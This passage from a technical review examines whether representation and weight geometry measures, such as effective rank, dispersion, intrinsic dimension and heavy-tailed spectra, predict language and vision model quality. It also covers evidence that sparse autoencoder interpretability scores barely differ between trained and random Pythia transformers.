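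RankMe and SciQ accuracy rose together during the expansion, but their correlation across all of each model's checkpoints was negative, between −0.62 and −0.89. This overall correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase, so it doesn't show that a lower rank is better. Training time is also a confound because SciQ accuracy mostly rises with more training. The correlations therefore don't show that rank helps predict accuracy once the loss or the number of training steps is known.

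Another experiment shows that the axes with the most variance may not matter most. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest axes of Pythia-1B's activations, SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about what guessing among four options would give. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. They take this as a reason to use measures of the whole spectrum, such as RankMe. But RankMe weights each axis by its share of the variance, so a few large axes that the task doesn't need can strongly affect the score.

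### Why the rank changes direction

The phases may have more to do with the training objective than with language. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a tiny linear classifier that had fewer dimensions than classes and was trained on data where some classes were much more common than others. The classifier first separated the common classes, then spread out its representations, and finally fitted in the rare classes by reusing directions that were already strong. When the researchers removed either condition, or replaced the usual loss for predicting categories with squared error, the rank kept growing and the compression phase never occurred.

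Language models normally meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the activation vector. We should therefore expect compression in many runs, including some that turn out badly. Li and colleagues studied finished model families that their developers considered good enough to release. To test whether rank indicates training health, we would also need to check whether it behaves differently in failed runs.

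Other work supports the general pattern but not a fixed timetable. In the new training runs of *Logic Before Language* (2026), the phases varied in timing and strength across layers. Models trained on formal logic before ordinary text had a much lower effective rank in the middle and later stages, so a threshold from one run could fail on another with different data. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports expansion followed by compression using measures from information theory, but a smaller model completed only the expansion and never came close to optimal compression. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found the same drop, recovery and late decline in Pythia-1.4B using a different measure. Li and colleagues had already studied Pythia, so this result is better evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the measure than that it holds for other models.

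The rank also rises and falls during training after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that the rank rose while the model learned from example responses and human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. After 2,400 steps of this last stage, the model was more likely to solve a competition maths problem within 16 attempts, but less likely within 256. Whether the lower rank went with better performance therefore depended on how many attempts the model was allowed.

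### Predicting a transition before it happens

Both curves are much easier to interpret once training is over. Hoogland and colleagues found their boundaries by smoothing the curve using points on both sides, so they could mark a boundary only after training had moved past it. Similarly, nobody can be sure that the effective rank has peaked until it has fallen for a while.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues knew of no transition that the LLC had predicted in advance, and they described nearly all evidence for other internal warning signs as retrospective. For example, researchers have found that the attention circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau in a model's factual knowledge, before its performance improves. That gap could leave time for a warning, but the finding doesn't show that anyone could have recognised one during training. On two small sequence tasks,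 the curvature signal in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* also rose early, but its lead times come from finished runs.

Howe's forecasts of induction are an exception. Howe fixed a rule in advance and tested it on new runs, though the rule used a known precursor head and not the LLC or the effective rank. Howe also looked for this precursor, the previous-token head, in public models. In five versions of Pythia, the head had formed by about 1 billion tokens, when the ability to continue repeated sequences was still almost absent. By about 2 billion tokens, all five had the ability. Two generations of OLMo models developed in the same order. However, we can't tell from these models whether the head's timing predicts differences between runs, because the Pythia models all changed at the same point and there was only one run for each set-up.

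Howe also had to change the forecasting rule. The first rule added a fixed 975 steps to the time when the head formed, but halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap. The revised rule multiplied the head's formation time by about 1.19, and its interval contained the true time in all five new runs at a learning rate Howe hadn't tried. This is good evidence that forecasting can work for one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, but for most abilities, nobody knows what the precursor is.

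Training settings alone can predict much of the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of steps before induction heads form:

steps = e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. For models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, which are also the formula's inputs. The formula may not hold for very different models. For Hoogland and colleagues' language model, with 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, it predicts that induction heads form at about 1,400 steps, but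 they formed after step 8,500. That model had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the usual size for the models the formula was based on, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the timing.

Where such a formula works, an internal measurement is useful only if it explains the remaining differences between runs with identical settings. These differences were modest in Howe's 30 runs, where induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Even a perfect forecast of when induction appears wouldn't show which model will end up better. Aoyama and colleagues found that earlier formation of induction heads did not consistently go with either lower or higher final validation loss.

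## Ranking finished models by the geometry of their representations and weights

People who download a finished model rarely see its training curves, but they can inspect its weights and collect its activations on any text or images. Several research groups have proposed computing a single number from these, without labelled data, and ranking models by it. During pretraining, the effective rank rises and falls while the model keeps improving, so it is a poor guide to how far training has progressed. Finished models might be easier to compare because all have completed training. Model quality here means held-out loss, benchmark accuracy or, for vision models, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations.

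### High rank as a sign of a good model

Ranking models this way took hold in computer vision. In 2023, Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, which compares models trained on unlabeled images by the effective rank of their representations. They expected models with a higher rank to do better on later tasks. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) traces this reasoning to a theorem from 1965. The more useful directions a representation has, the more likely a flat boundary can separate two classes.

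In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried the measure on language models. They pretrained a small model four times on about 1 trillion tokens, changing only the peak learning rate. Each resulting model then went through mid-training, a shorter stage on data chosen to improve knowledge, maths and coding. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

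| Peak learning rate | MMLU after pretraining | RankMe after pretraining | MMLU after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 27.9% | 22.0 | 36.3% |
| 0.002 | 27.7% | 20.2 | 34.0% |
| 0.001 | 26.9% | 14.2 | 29.0% |
| 0.0004 | 27.5% | 7.8 | 27.6% |

After pretraining, the four models scored within about a point of each other, but their ranks differed almost threefold. Ordering the models by these ranks gave the same order as their scores after mid-training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate led the model to use more of its parameters, which let mid-training improve it more.

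If this held in general, rank would reveal potential that a benchmark misses. However, scores this close to 25% mostly reflect guessing, so almost any informative measure would have beaten MMLU at this stage. Pretraining loss would be the natural comparison, but the paper doesn't give it for these runs. The learning rate also puts the four runs in the right order, so someone who knew it would have learned nothing more from the rank. A random ordering of four runs would be right one time in 24, and Zhao and colleagues call the study preliminary.

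### Dispersion within and between models

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, proposed a simpler measure. (They are a different group from Li, Agrawal and colleagues, who followed the effective rank through pretraining.) They take the final-layer activation for each of many passages and compute

dispersion = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

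Two activations that point the same way contribute 0, and two at right angles contribute 1.

Their main experiment used 100,000 passages and models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. For each model, they sorted the passages by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Passages that the model predicted well had more dispersed activations than those it predicted badly. But this compares texts within one model, so it doesn't show that a model with more dispersed activations is better than another.

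In a second experiment, Li and colleagues put together sets of 100 questions of which a model had answered a chosen share correctly. On MMLU, the dispersion of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.080 when all its answers were wrong to 0.140 when all were right, while the perplexity of the questions hardly changed. Within one model, dispersion therefore contained information that perplexity did not. But dispersion values were not comparable between models. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.153 with all answers right, higher than the larger model. On QuAIL, a reading test, a 1-billion-parameter model had a dispersion of 0.188 with every answer wrong, more than twice the 8-billion-parameter model's 0.089 with every answer right.

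The researchers estimated MMLU accuracy from dispersion with an error of about 2 percentage points, but they first had to label a fifth of the questions for each model. Those labels already give a direct estimate of accuracy.

To choose between models, Li and colleagues suggest a different quantity, the dispersion gap, which they compute from the output weights alone. For maths, they take the weight vectors for the digits and add two averages: the distance between digits, and the distance from digits to ordinary words. They report that the gap ranks nine Qwen models on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a single mistake. The distances they list cover eight models and give a different picture:

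| Model | Dispersion gap | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.13 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.59 | 49.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.64 | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.43 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.09 | 55.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.15 | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.15 | 55.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.21 | 93.9% |

The gap ranks models of the same size correctly at maths, but across all eight models Spearman's correlation is only 0.43, and the worst model at maths has a larger gap than two of the 7-billion-parameter models. With cosine distance in place of straight-line distance, the correlation drops to 0.15. For code, straight-line distance ranks four Llama models correctly, but with cosine distance Llama2-7B has the largest gap, although it is the weakest of the four at code. Li and colleagues recommend the gap only as a rough first filter among models of one family and size,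 and their figures support that limited use.

They also measured the gap at 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, where it correlated with accuracy on school maths problems (0.90) and coding (0.95). The gap and both accuracies rise with training time, so high correlations are unsurprising.

Interventions offer better evidence that dispersion itself matters. Li and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with an extra penalty that either pushed activations apart or squeezed them together. After 1,000 steps at the best learning rate, pushing them apart lowered perplexity from 83.0 to 82.0, while squeezing them together raised it to 101.7. But these results don't show which of two normally trained models is better.

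### What happens when training settings vary

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, ran a controlled comparison of a kind the earlier work lacked. They trained 108 OLMo-style models, 18 at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings). Within each size they varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate, final learning rate and number of training tokens. They mainly studied the unembedding matrix, the last set of weights, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They expressed its effective rank as a percentage of the largest possible value.

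Models with a higher rank generally had a lower loss on held-out text from the training distribution, with a Spearman correlation of −0.70. But models with nearly equal losses could have very different ranks. The rank ranged from 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the smallest models with a loss around 6.5.

Model size doesn't explain the overall correlation, because the correlation was about as strong within each size. Most of it disappeared when Kulkarni and colleagues also controlled for the training settings, by comparing only the parts of rank and loss that the settings don't predict:

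| Parameters | Correlation of rank with loss | With settings controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | −0.66 | 0.02 |
| 8 million | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| 16 million | −0.66 | −0.24 |
| 28 million | −0.61 | −0.23 |
| 40 million | −0.71 | −0.26 |
| 75 million | −0.62 | −0.48 |

Across all 108 models, controlling for the settings weakened the correlation from −0.70 to −0.13, or to −0.26 in a second version of the analysis. Adding rank to a forecast based on model size, computing budget and token count didn't improve the forecast.

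Training settings that raised the rank did not always lower the loss. As batches grew, the rank kept rising, but the loss fell and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues think that in small batches a few common tokens dominate each update and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, although the two smallest model sizes did best with weak decay. Runs that ended with the learning rate at 10% of its peak had higher ranks but also higher losses than runs that lowered it further.

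Training on more tokens raised the rank and lowered the loss, as we would expect if higher rank indicates a better model. But the researchers also increased the batch size from 32 to 512 sequences as they added tokens, to keep the number of steps manageable, so batch size alone could explain the higher rank.

Another weakness of effective rank is that an untrained unembedding matrix would outscore most of the trained ones. A tall matrix of random numbers has nearly equal singular values, so its effective rank is close to the maximum. Kulkarni and colleagues make the related point that very large batches can leave the matrix with a high rank but little information, much like a random one.

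Rank was also a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. Its correlation with the models' loss on programming languages was −0.67, but only −0.04 after a linear correction for model size and token count. Loss on ordinary held-out text was a better predictor, with an almost linear relationship to loss on code.

### Does low rank make small models deteriorate?

Some small Pythia models get worse towards the end of pretraining, and earlier researchers blamed a collapse in the rank of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues confirmed that the loss of Pythia-14M rises as the rank drops sharply. They then trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward parts ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. A second version, trained on fewer tokens with a small batch, ended with a much lower rank,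 but its loss still didn't get worse.

Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause the decline. The researchers suspect Pythia's parallel attention, but they didn't test it on its own. A sudden drop in rank might still be a useful alarm, since the healthy low-rank model's rank fell gradually. However, a single Pythia run can't show how often it would be a false alarm.

Low rank sometimes accompanied damage from quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had good losses despite extremely low ranks, but got much worse after quantization. Their losses before quantization did not predict this. But across all the models, the correlation between rank and loss after quantization was only −0.21 after controlling for settings, so low rank is a useful warning mainly in extreme cases.

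### MobileLLM-R1 reconsidered

These results weaken the argument from the four MobileLLM-R1 runs but don't refute it. Zhao and colleagues varied only the learning rate, and both the rank and the later scores changed with it. The 108 models show that a training setting can affect rank and performance separately. If the learning rate did this in the four runs, the link between rank and scores would not hold when someone varied a different setting, and the four runs can't rule this out.

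However, the MobileLLM-R1 experiment measured the rank of output embeddings, while Kulkarni and colleagues measured the rank of the unembedding matrix. Learning rate had little effect on that rank in their 108 models, so they didn't reproduce the threefold difference. Their largest model is also small, and the correlation that remained after the controls was strongest at that size. They suggest this is because the larger models were closer to their ideal batch size, where high rank and low loss tend to coincide. They warn against firm conclusions because they had only 18 models of each size.

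Their closest match to the MobileLLM-R1 experiment tests whether the rank of final-layer activations predicts loss after further training. They fine-tuned the models on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages. In both cases the raw correlation between rank and loss was about 0.91, so models with a higher activation rank did worse. After a linear correction for size and token count, the correlation was slightly negative. With all settings controlled, it was −0.31 on the mathematical pages, which is the direction Zhao and colleagues would expect. Adding activation rank to a forecast based on size, computing budget and tokens explained another 3% of the variance in loss on those pages and 7% on Python. These results are consistent with a modest effect, much weaker than the perfect ordering of the four runs would suggest. A better test would compare rank with pretraining loss across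 several runs at each learning rate.

### Intrinsic dimension in 260 vision models

Vision researchers have many more finished models to compare. Arputharaj and colleagues collected 260 and measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort images from six datasets using each model's final activations. They compared these accuracies with seven label-free metrics and found that intrinsic dimension tracked accuracy most closely.

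The effective rank counts the straight directions along which activations vary. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers it takes to specify a position among the activations, even if they lie on a curved surface. A tangled wire in a box extends in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1, because distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

The estimate uses only each activation's two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second nearest divided by the distance to the nearest. In a space with many dimensions, volume grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first, so μ is close to 1. For N activations, the estimate that makes the observed ratios most likely is

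intrinsic dimension = N ÷ (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

If ln μ averages 0.1, the intrinsic dimension is 10, and if it averages 0.05, the dimension is 20.

The Spearman correlations with accuracy were as follows:

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | RankMe | RankMe ÷ vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
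| Flowers-102 (flowers) | −0.76 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | −0.55 |

A lower intrinsic dimension correlated with higher accuracy on every dataset, though only weakly on scenes and satellite images. The ImageNet result is less convincing because most of the models had been trained on ImageNet. Model size doesn't seem to explain the correlation, which remained statistically significant on every dataset except Places-365 after Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters.

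Even so, the link depended on the kind of model. On CIFAR-100 the correlation was −0.81 among ConvNeXt models but −0.06 among ResNets, though both are convolutional designs. Among the 209 models trained with labels, intrinsic dimension was a significant predictor on only three of the six datasets. Among the 32 trained without labels, it was significant on five, with correlations from −0.46 to −0.88.

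RankMe's correlations were modest when all architectures were pooled, but often high within a single architecture, between 0.60 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100. These high correlations may mainly reflect each model's width, which anyone can read from its configuration file, because a model with longer activation vectors can reach a higher RankMe. Dividing RankMe by the vector length changed the CIFAR-100 correlations within the four architectures to 0.27, −0.54, −0.42 and 0.11.

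RankMe also did poorly on the models it was meant for, those trained without labels. It was a significant predictor for them on only two of the six datasets. This isn't quite a test of the original proposal, which measured the rank in an extra network attached during training. Developers usually discard that network before releasing a model, so people choosing among public models usually can't use the original version.

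Self-Cluster, a metric closely related to dispersion, measures how much activations bunch in similar directions. For models trained without labels, lower Self-Cluster was associated with higher accuracy on five datasets, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.91. For models trained with labels, none of the six correlations was significant. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the difference to training objectives. Many methods that learn without labels explicitly spread activations out to keep them from all collapsing to one point, while ordinary training with labels has no such incentive.

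The comparison also tested alpha-ReQ, the exponent that describes how quickly variance falls from one axis to the next. Its inventors had argued that representations are best when the exponent is near 1. Among models with an exponent below 1, accuracy should therefore rise as the exponent approaches 1, but on CIFAR-100 it fell, with a correlation of −0.54. The exponent also depended on which part of the variance curve the researchers fitted.

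Another apparent success was due to the way accuracy was tested. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on Places-365. When the researchers replaced the least-squares classifier with one that copies the label of the nearest training image, the correlation fell to 0.04. The condition number affects how least squares behaves numerically, so it had predicted how well the classifier would work more than how good the activations were. Intrinsic dimension gave similar results with both classifiers.

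### Power laws in the weights

All of the activation measures need some inputs to run through the model. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, claimed that the weights alone are enough. For each layer with weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and the upper end of their distribution roughly follows a power law:

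density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. With α = 2, a tenth of the eigenvalues in an ideal tail are more than ten times the value where the tail begins, compared with a thousandth with α = 4. This alpha describes weights, unlike alpha-ReQ, which describes activations. Martin and colleagues borrow from statistical physics and take a heavy tail as a sign that training has built correlations at many scales into the layer. They expect values between about 2 and 4 in well-trained networks and treat values far above 6 as a sign of trouble. Their free tool, WeightWatcher, fits alpha.

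To compare whole models, they mostly use weighted alpha, the average over layers of α × log λmax, where λmax is the layer's largest eigenvalue. Lower values should mean better models. They tested this on published image classifiers, comparing models within each design series. Kendall's rank correlation between weighted alpha and accuracy was −1.0 for five ResNets and four DenseNets, −0.93 for six VGG networks and −0.89 for a larger set of 19 ResNets.

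Those are impressive numbers for a method that uses no data, but simpler measures came close. The average log of λmax, without any power law, did equally well on the three small series and reached −0.79 on the large one. Counting layers would also have recovered much of the ranking, because in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series the shallowest model was the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate.

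Weighted alpha ranked two language models in the wrong order. The original GPT and GPT-2 small have the same architecture, but GPT-2 small had more and better training data. Weighted alpha was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT-2 small, where lower is supposed to be better. Martin and colleagues explain that many of GPT's layers had unusually small largest eigenvalues, which pulled the weighted average down. Plain alpha did indicate a problem, since it was unusually large for many of GPT's layers. The researchers therefore recommend weighted alpha for comparing good models and plain alpha for telling good models from poorly trained ones. A user who doesn't know which situation applies would have to look at both. One pair of models is also weak evidence for the rule.

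Plain alpha can also mislead when models differ in design. In the contest, its relationship with accuracy reversed once Martin and Mahoney pooled classifiers of different depths. The layer-by-layer measurements from 2020 suggest how such a reversal can happen. In VGG networks, alpha rose from about 2 in the first layers to about 5 in the last convolutional ones. Deeper versions reached higher values and were also more accurate, so adding depth raised both alpha and accuracy. In the deepest ResNet, by contrast, alpha stayed near 2 until close to the final layers. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

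### A statistical account of heavy tails

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) try to explain why these measures work, using Bayesian statistics. They describe the earlier successes in vision as holding for comparisons within a group. Their co-author Mahoney helped develop the measures.

Their starting point is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels given the network's last-layer activations, averaged over all possible final-layer weights. Activations that make the labels easy to fit with small weights have a high marginal likelihood. The negative logarithm of this quantity is the free energy, so lower is better. Normally, computing it requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the final-layer weights contain all the information needed to compare models trained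 on the same data:

F = (r/2m) × sum of eigenvalues − (1/2m) × sum of their logarithms + ½ ln(2π/r)

The eigenvalues are those of WᵀW for the final layer, m is the number of outputs and r is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Choosing the r that makes F smallest reduces the formula to

F = constant + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of eigenvalues ÷ geometric mean of eigenvalues)

The two means are equal when all the eigenvalues are equal, and their ratio grows as the eigenvalues become more uneven. Two eigenvalues of 5 give a ratio of 1, while eigenvalues of 1 and 9 have means of 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.67. This seems to contradict the older theory, because a heavy tail is a very uneven set of eigenvalues.

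The researchers reconcile the two by modelling the eigenvalues with a distribution shaped by two parameters, κ and β. For a given κ, free energy is lowest at one ratio of κ to β, so a tail can be too heavy as well as too light. Once a model has reached that ratio, raising κ lowers the free energy further. In trained vision models, the ratio was related to whether the model underfitted or overfitted its data. Language models reached the best ratio early in training, and κ then rose as their performance improved.

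Wilson and colleagues report that free energy predicts test accuracy for ImageNet classifiers and for the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. But the derivation fits language models less well than classifiers. It assumes squared error and a network that fits its training targets exactly, which large language models don't do, as the researchers acknowledge. It also requires more activation dimensions than outputs, but a language model's vocabulary is far larger than its activation vector. They derive a second formula for that case, though it doesn't strictly allow comparisons between models of different widths. Empirically, it still correlates with accuracy across widths, but no derivation supports this.

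A language model's final layer is the unembedding matrix, which Kulkarni and colleagues studied. Free energy at the best r and effective rank are different functions of this matrix's singular values, but both measure how even those values are. Batch size and weight decay changed that evenness without reliably changing the loss, so they may confound free energy as they do effective rank. A correlation across the sizes of one model family can't rule this out, because larger models are usually better anyway. The 108 models would allow a much stricter test, because their settings are known and their sizes are matched.

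## Sparse autoencoders on trained and random transformers

An untrained unembedding matrix can have a higher effective rank than a trained one, so effective rank fails the simplest null test. SAE scores need the same check, because an SAE will find features in any activations, and a language model will write a description of almost any set of passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, comparing SAEs trained on finished Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on random-weight versions of the same models. The finished models can predict text and the random ones can't, so the two groups differ greatly in quality.

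### How fuzzing scores a feature

Most of the auto-interpretability scores in the comparison come from a test called fuzzing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* as a way to judge descriptions of SAE features that takes little compute. They first run text through the model being studied and record where each feature is active. They then show a language model 40 short passages with the feature's active tokens marked and ask it for a short description of the feature. Finally, they give a language model the description and new passages, some with marks around tokens where the feature is active and others with marks around tokens where it isn't. The model has to pick out the passages that are marked correctly.

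Suppose a feature fires on the word "trainers" and is described as "the word 'trainers'". Given this description, the scorer should accept a passage with "trainers" marked in a sentence about running shoes and reject one with "club" marked in a sentence about tennis. Heap and colleagues report the AUROC of these judgements, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In a second test, detection, the passages have no marks, and the scoring model predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In the older simulation test, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, which costs much more. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. Fuzzing scores also agreed best with human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69 across 81 descriptions, compared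 with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But Paulo and colleagues noted that a description can score well on fuzzing by naming the right tokens, even if it leaves out the contexts in which the feature fires.

### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five versions of each Pythia model:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
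| Step 0 | Values before training began | Values before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random | Trained |
| Control | Trained | New random noise for every token |

In the re-randomised versions, each weight matrix was replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In the control, a word gets a different random vector each time it occurs, so the activations contain no consistent information about the text. Auto-interpretability was expected to be at chance in the control.

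The researchers used TopK SAEs with 32 active features per token and 64 features for each entry of the activation vector, or 32,768 features for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. They then sampled 100 features per SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the descriptions. For Pythia-6.9B, this took about 70 hours per version on a data-centre GPU.

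### Similar scores with and without training

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores were also similar for trained and random models.

The score seems to depend mainly on whether a word enters the network as the same vector each time. The control has all the trained weights but scores near 0.5, while networks with no trained weights score about as well as the fully trained model. Any ordinary language model represents a word with the same input vector each time, even before its first training step.

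Explained variance and the cosine similarity between the original activations and the SAE's reconstructions followed a broadly similar pattern, though a few very large activations can also distort explained variance. On both measures, the random versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the control, which often did far worse. Heap and colleagues suggest that the control's activations are hard to reconstruct because Gaussian noise has less structure than any other distribution with the same mean and variance.

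In the larger models, the step-0 networks differed more from the trained model than the re-randomised ones did on one measure, the L1 norm, which is the summed size of a token's feature activations. The researchers think this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, which re-randomising preserves. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints of a run could therefore mistake a change in weight size for a sign of learning.

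Loss recovered is meaningless for a random network, which has no predictive ability for the SAE to preserve. Suppose the network's loss is 10.9, about the same as guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, and falls to 10.8 when zeros replace a layer. If the SAE raises the loss to 11.0, the formula gives a loss recovered of 200%, although the SAE made the predictions worse. A researcher could tell that this network is untrained from its loss alone.

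Fuzzing scores rose with model size in both the trained and the random models, so a rise with scale is not evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the dictionary is responsible, because a larger SAE can have more specific features, which are easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues also found that SAEs with more features scored higher. Chance may contribute to other scores too. When Korznikov and colleagues froze an SAE's feature directions at random values, its best single feature for a concept still identified that concept with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE. They explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

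The overlap between trained and random models persisted when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and when they varied the dictionary size and sparsity for Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B they also tried a tiny SAE, with two features per activation entry and only four features active at once. Its explained variance and loss recovered differed clearly from those of the standard SAEs, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar.

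### Why random networks have sparse features

SAEs work on activations that combine a few active features from a much larger set, a structure called superposition. Heap and colleagues propose that random transformers might have this structure either because text already has it and random layers preserve it, or because random layers add it.

The first explanation is easy to show for a single linear layer. Let z be a long list of features, most of them close to zero, and let D be a matrix that squeezes z into a shorter vector x:

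x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The new vector has the same form as the old one. Its feature directions are the columns of WD instead of the columns of D, but z is the same sparse vector. An SAE could find these features whether W is trained or random.

Real transformers also contain non-linear steps, so the researchers tested a small random network with a ReLU layer. They drew 10,000 samples of three features that were usually small but occasionally very large, and compressed them into two dimensions. When plotted, the points formed one arm for each feature direction. After the random network processed the points, fewer of them lay between the arms, which suggests that the network sharpened this structure.

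A larger test used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty, SAEs recovered these features almost perfectly. After the data passed through the random network, the researchers no longer knew the true feature directions and couldn't check recovery, so they measured how sparse an SAE could be for a given explained variance. Before the random network, SAEs described the artificial data much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Afterwards the difference was small, so the network's outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word embeddings from language data also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

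Both causes are therefore plausible, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. The version with random embeddings shows that trained embeddings aren't necessary. Even a random embedding gives each token its own fixed vector, and each position holds only one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so the input is already very sparse. Only the control removes this sparsity.

### The tokens a feature fires on

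Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract features, even where the scores were similar. Many SAE features fire on only one token, so they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads across the vocabulary. If p(v) is token v's share of the feature's total activation, the token entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and the entropy rises as the feature's activity spreads more evenly over more tokens. They computed the entropy on the passages that activated each feature most. Their published values are all below 1, so they seem to have rescaled the formula.

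Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and didn't show this growth. One feature from layer 28 of a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B fired on the token "lat" in a *Los Angeles Times* web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. The passages share only those three letters. The language model did not identify this pattern and described the feature as nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts".

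For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues published detailed results for two randomly chosen features from each trained layer they studied. The averages of each pair show a problem with using fuzzing scores to judge a model:

| Layer | Average token entropy | Average fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
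| 24 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 28 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Sixteen features are too few to establish the exact trend, but the scores are lowest in the deep layers, where features respond to a wider range of tokens. If a better model has more features that are hard to describe, its average fuzzing score could be lower than a weaker model's.

High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality either, because the control had consistently high entropy. Its features fired on many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions were close to useless. In the random models, features with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores. Only the trained model had a group of features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, which fired on many different tokens for a reason that a language model could describe.

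The share of such features might be a better diagnostic than either average. But Heap and colleagues compared only trained and untrained networks, so they don't show whether this share increases as a trained model gets better. They also acknowledge that token entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness. A feature that fires only on the word "bank", and only when it means the side of a river, has an entropy of 0, although the network needs the context to tell which meaning is intended.

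### Where researchers did find a difference

Earlier work had found that training does affect SAE scores. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained one-layer transformer with a randomly weighted one, and their features got clearly different auto-interpretability scores. The random transformer had many single-token features. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for them.

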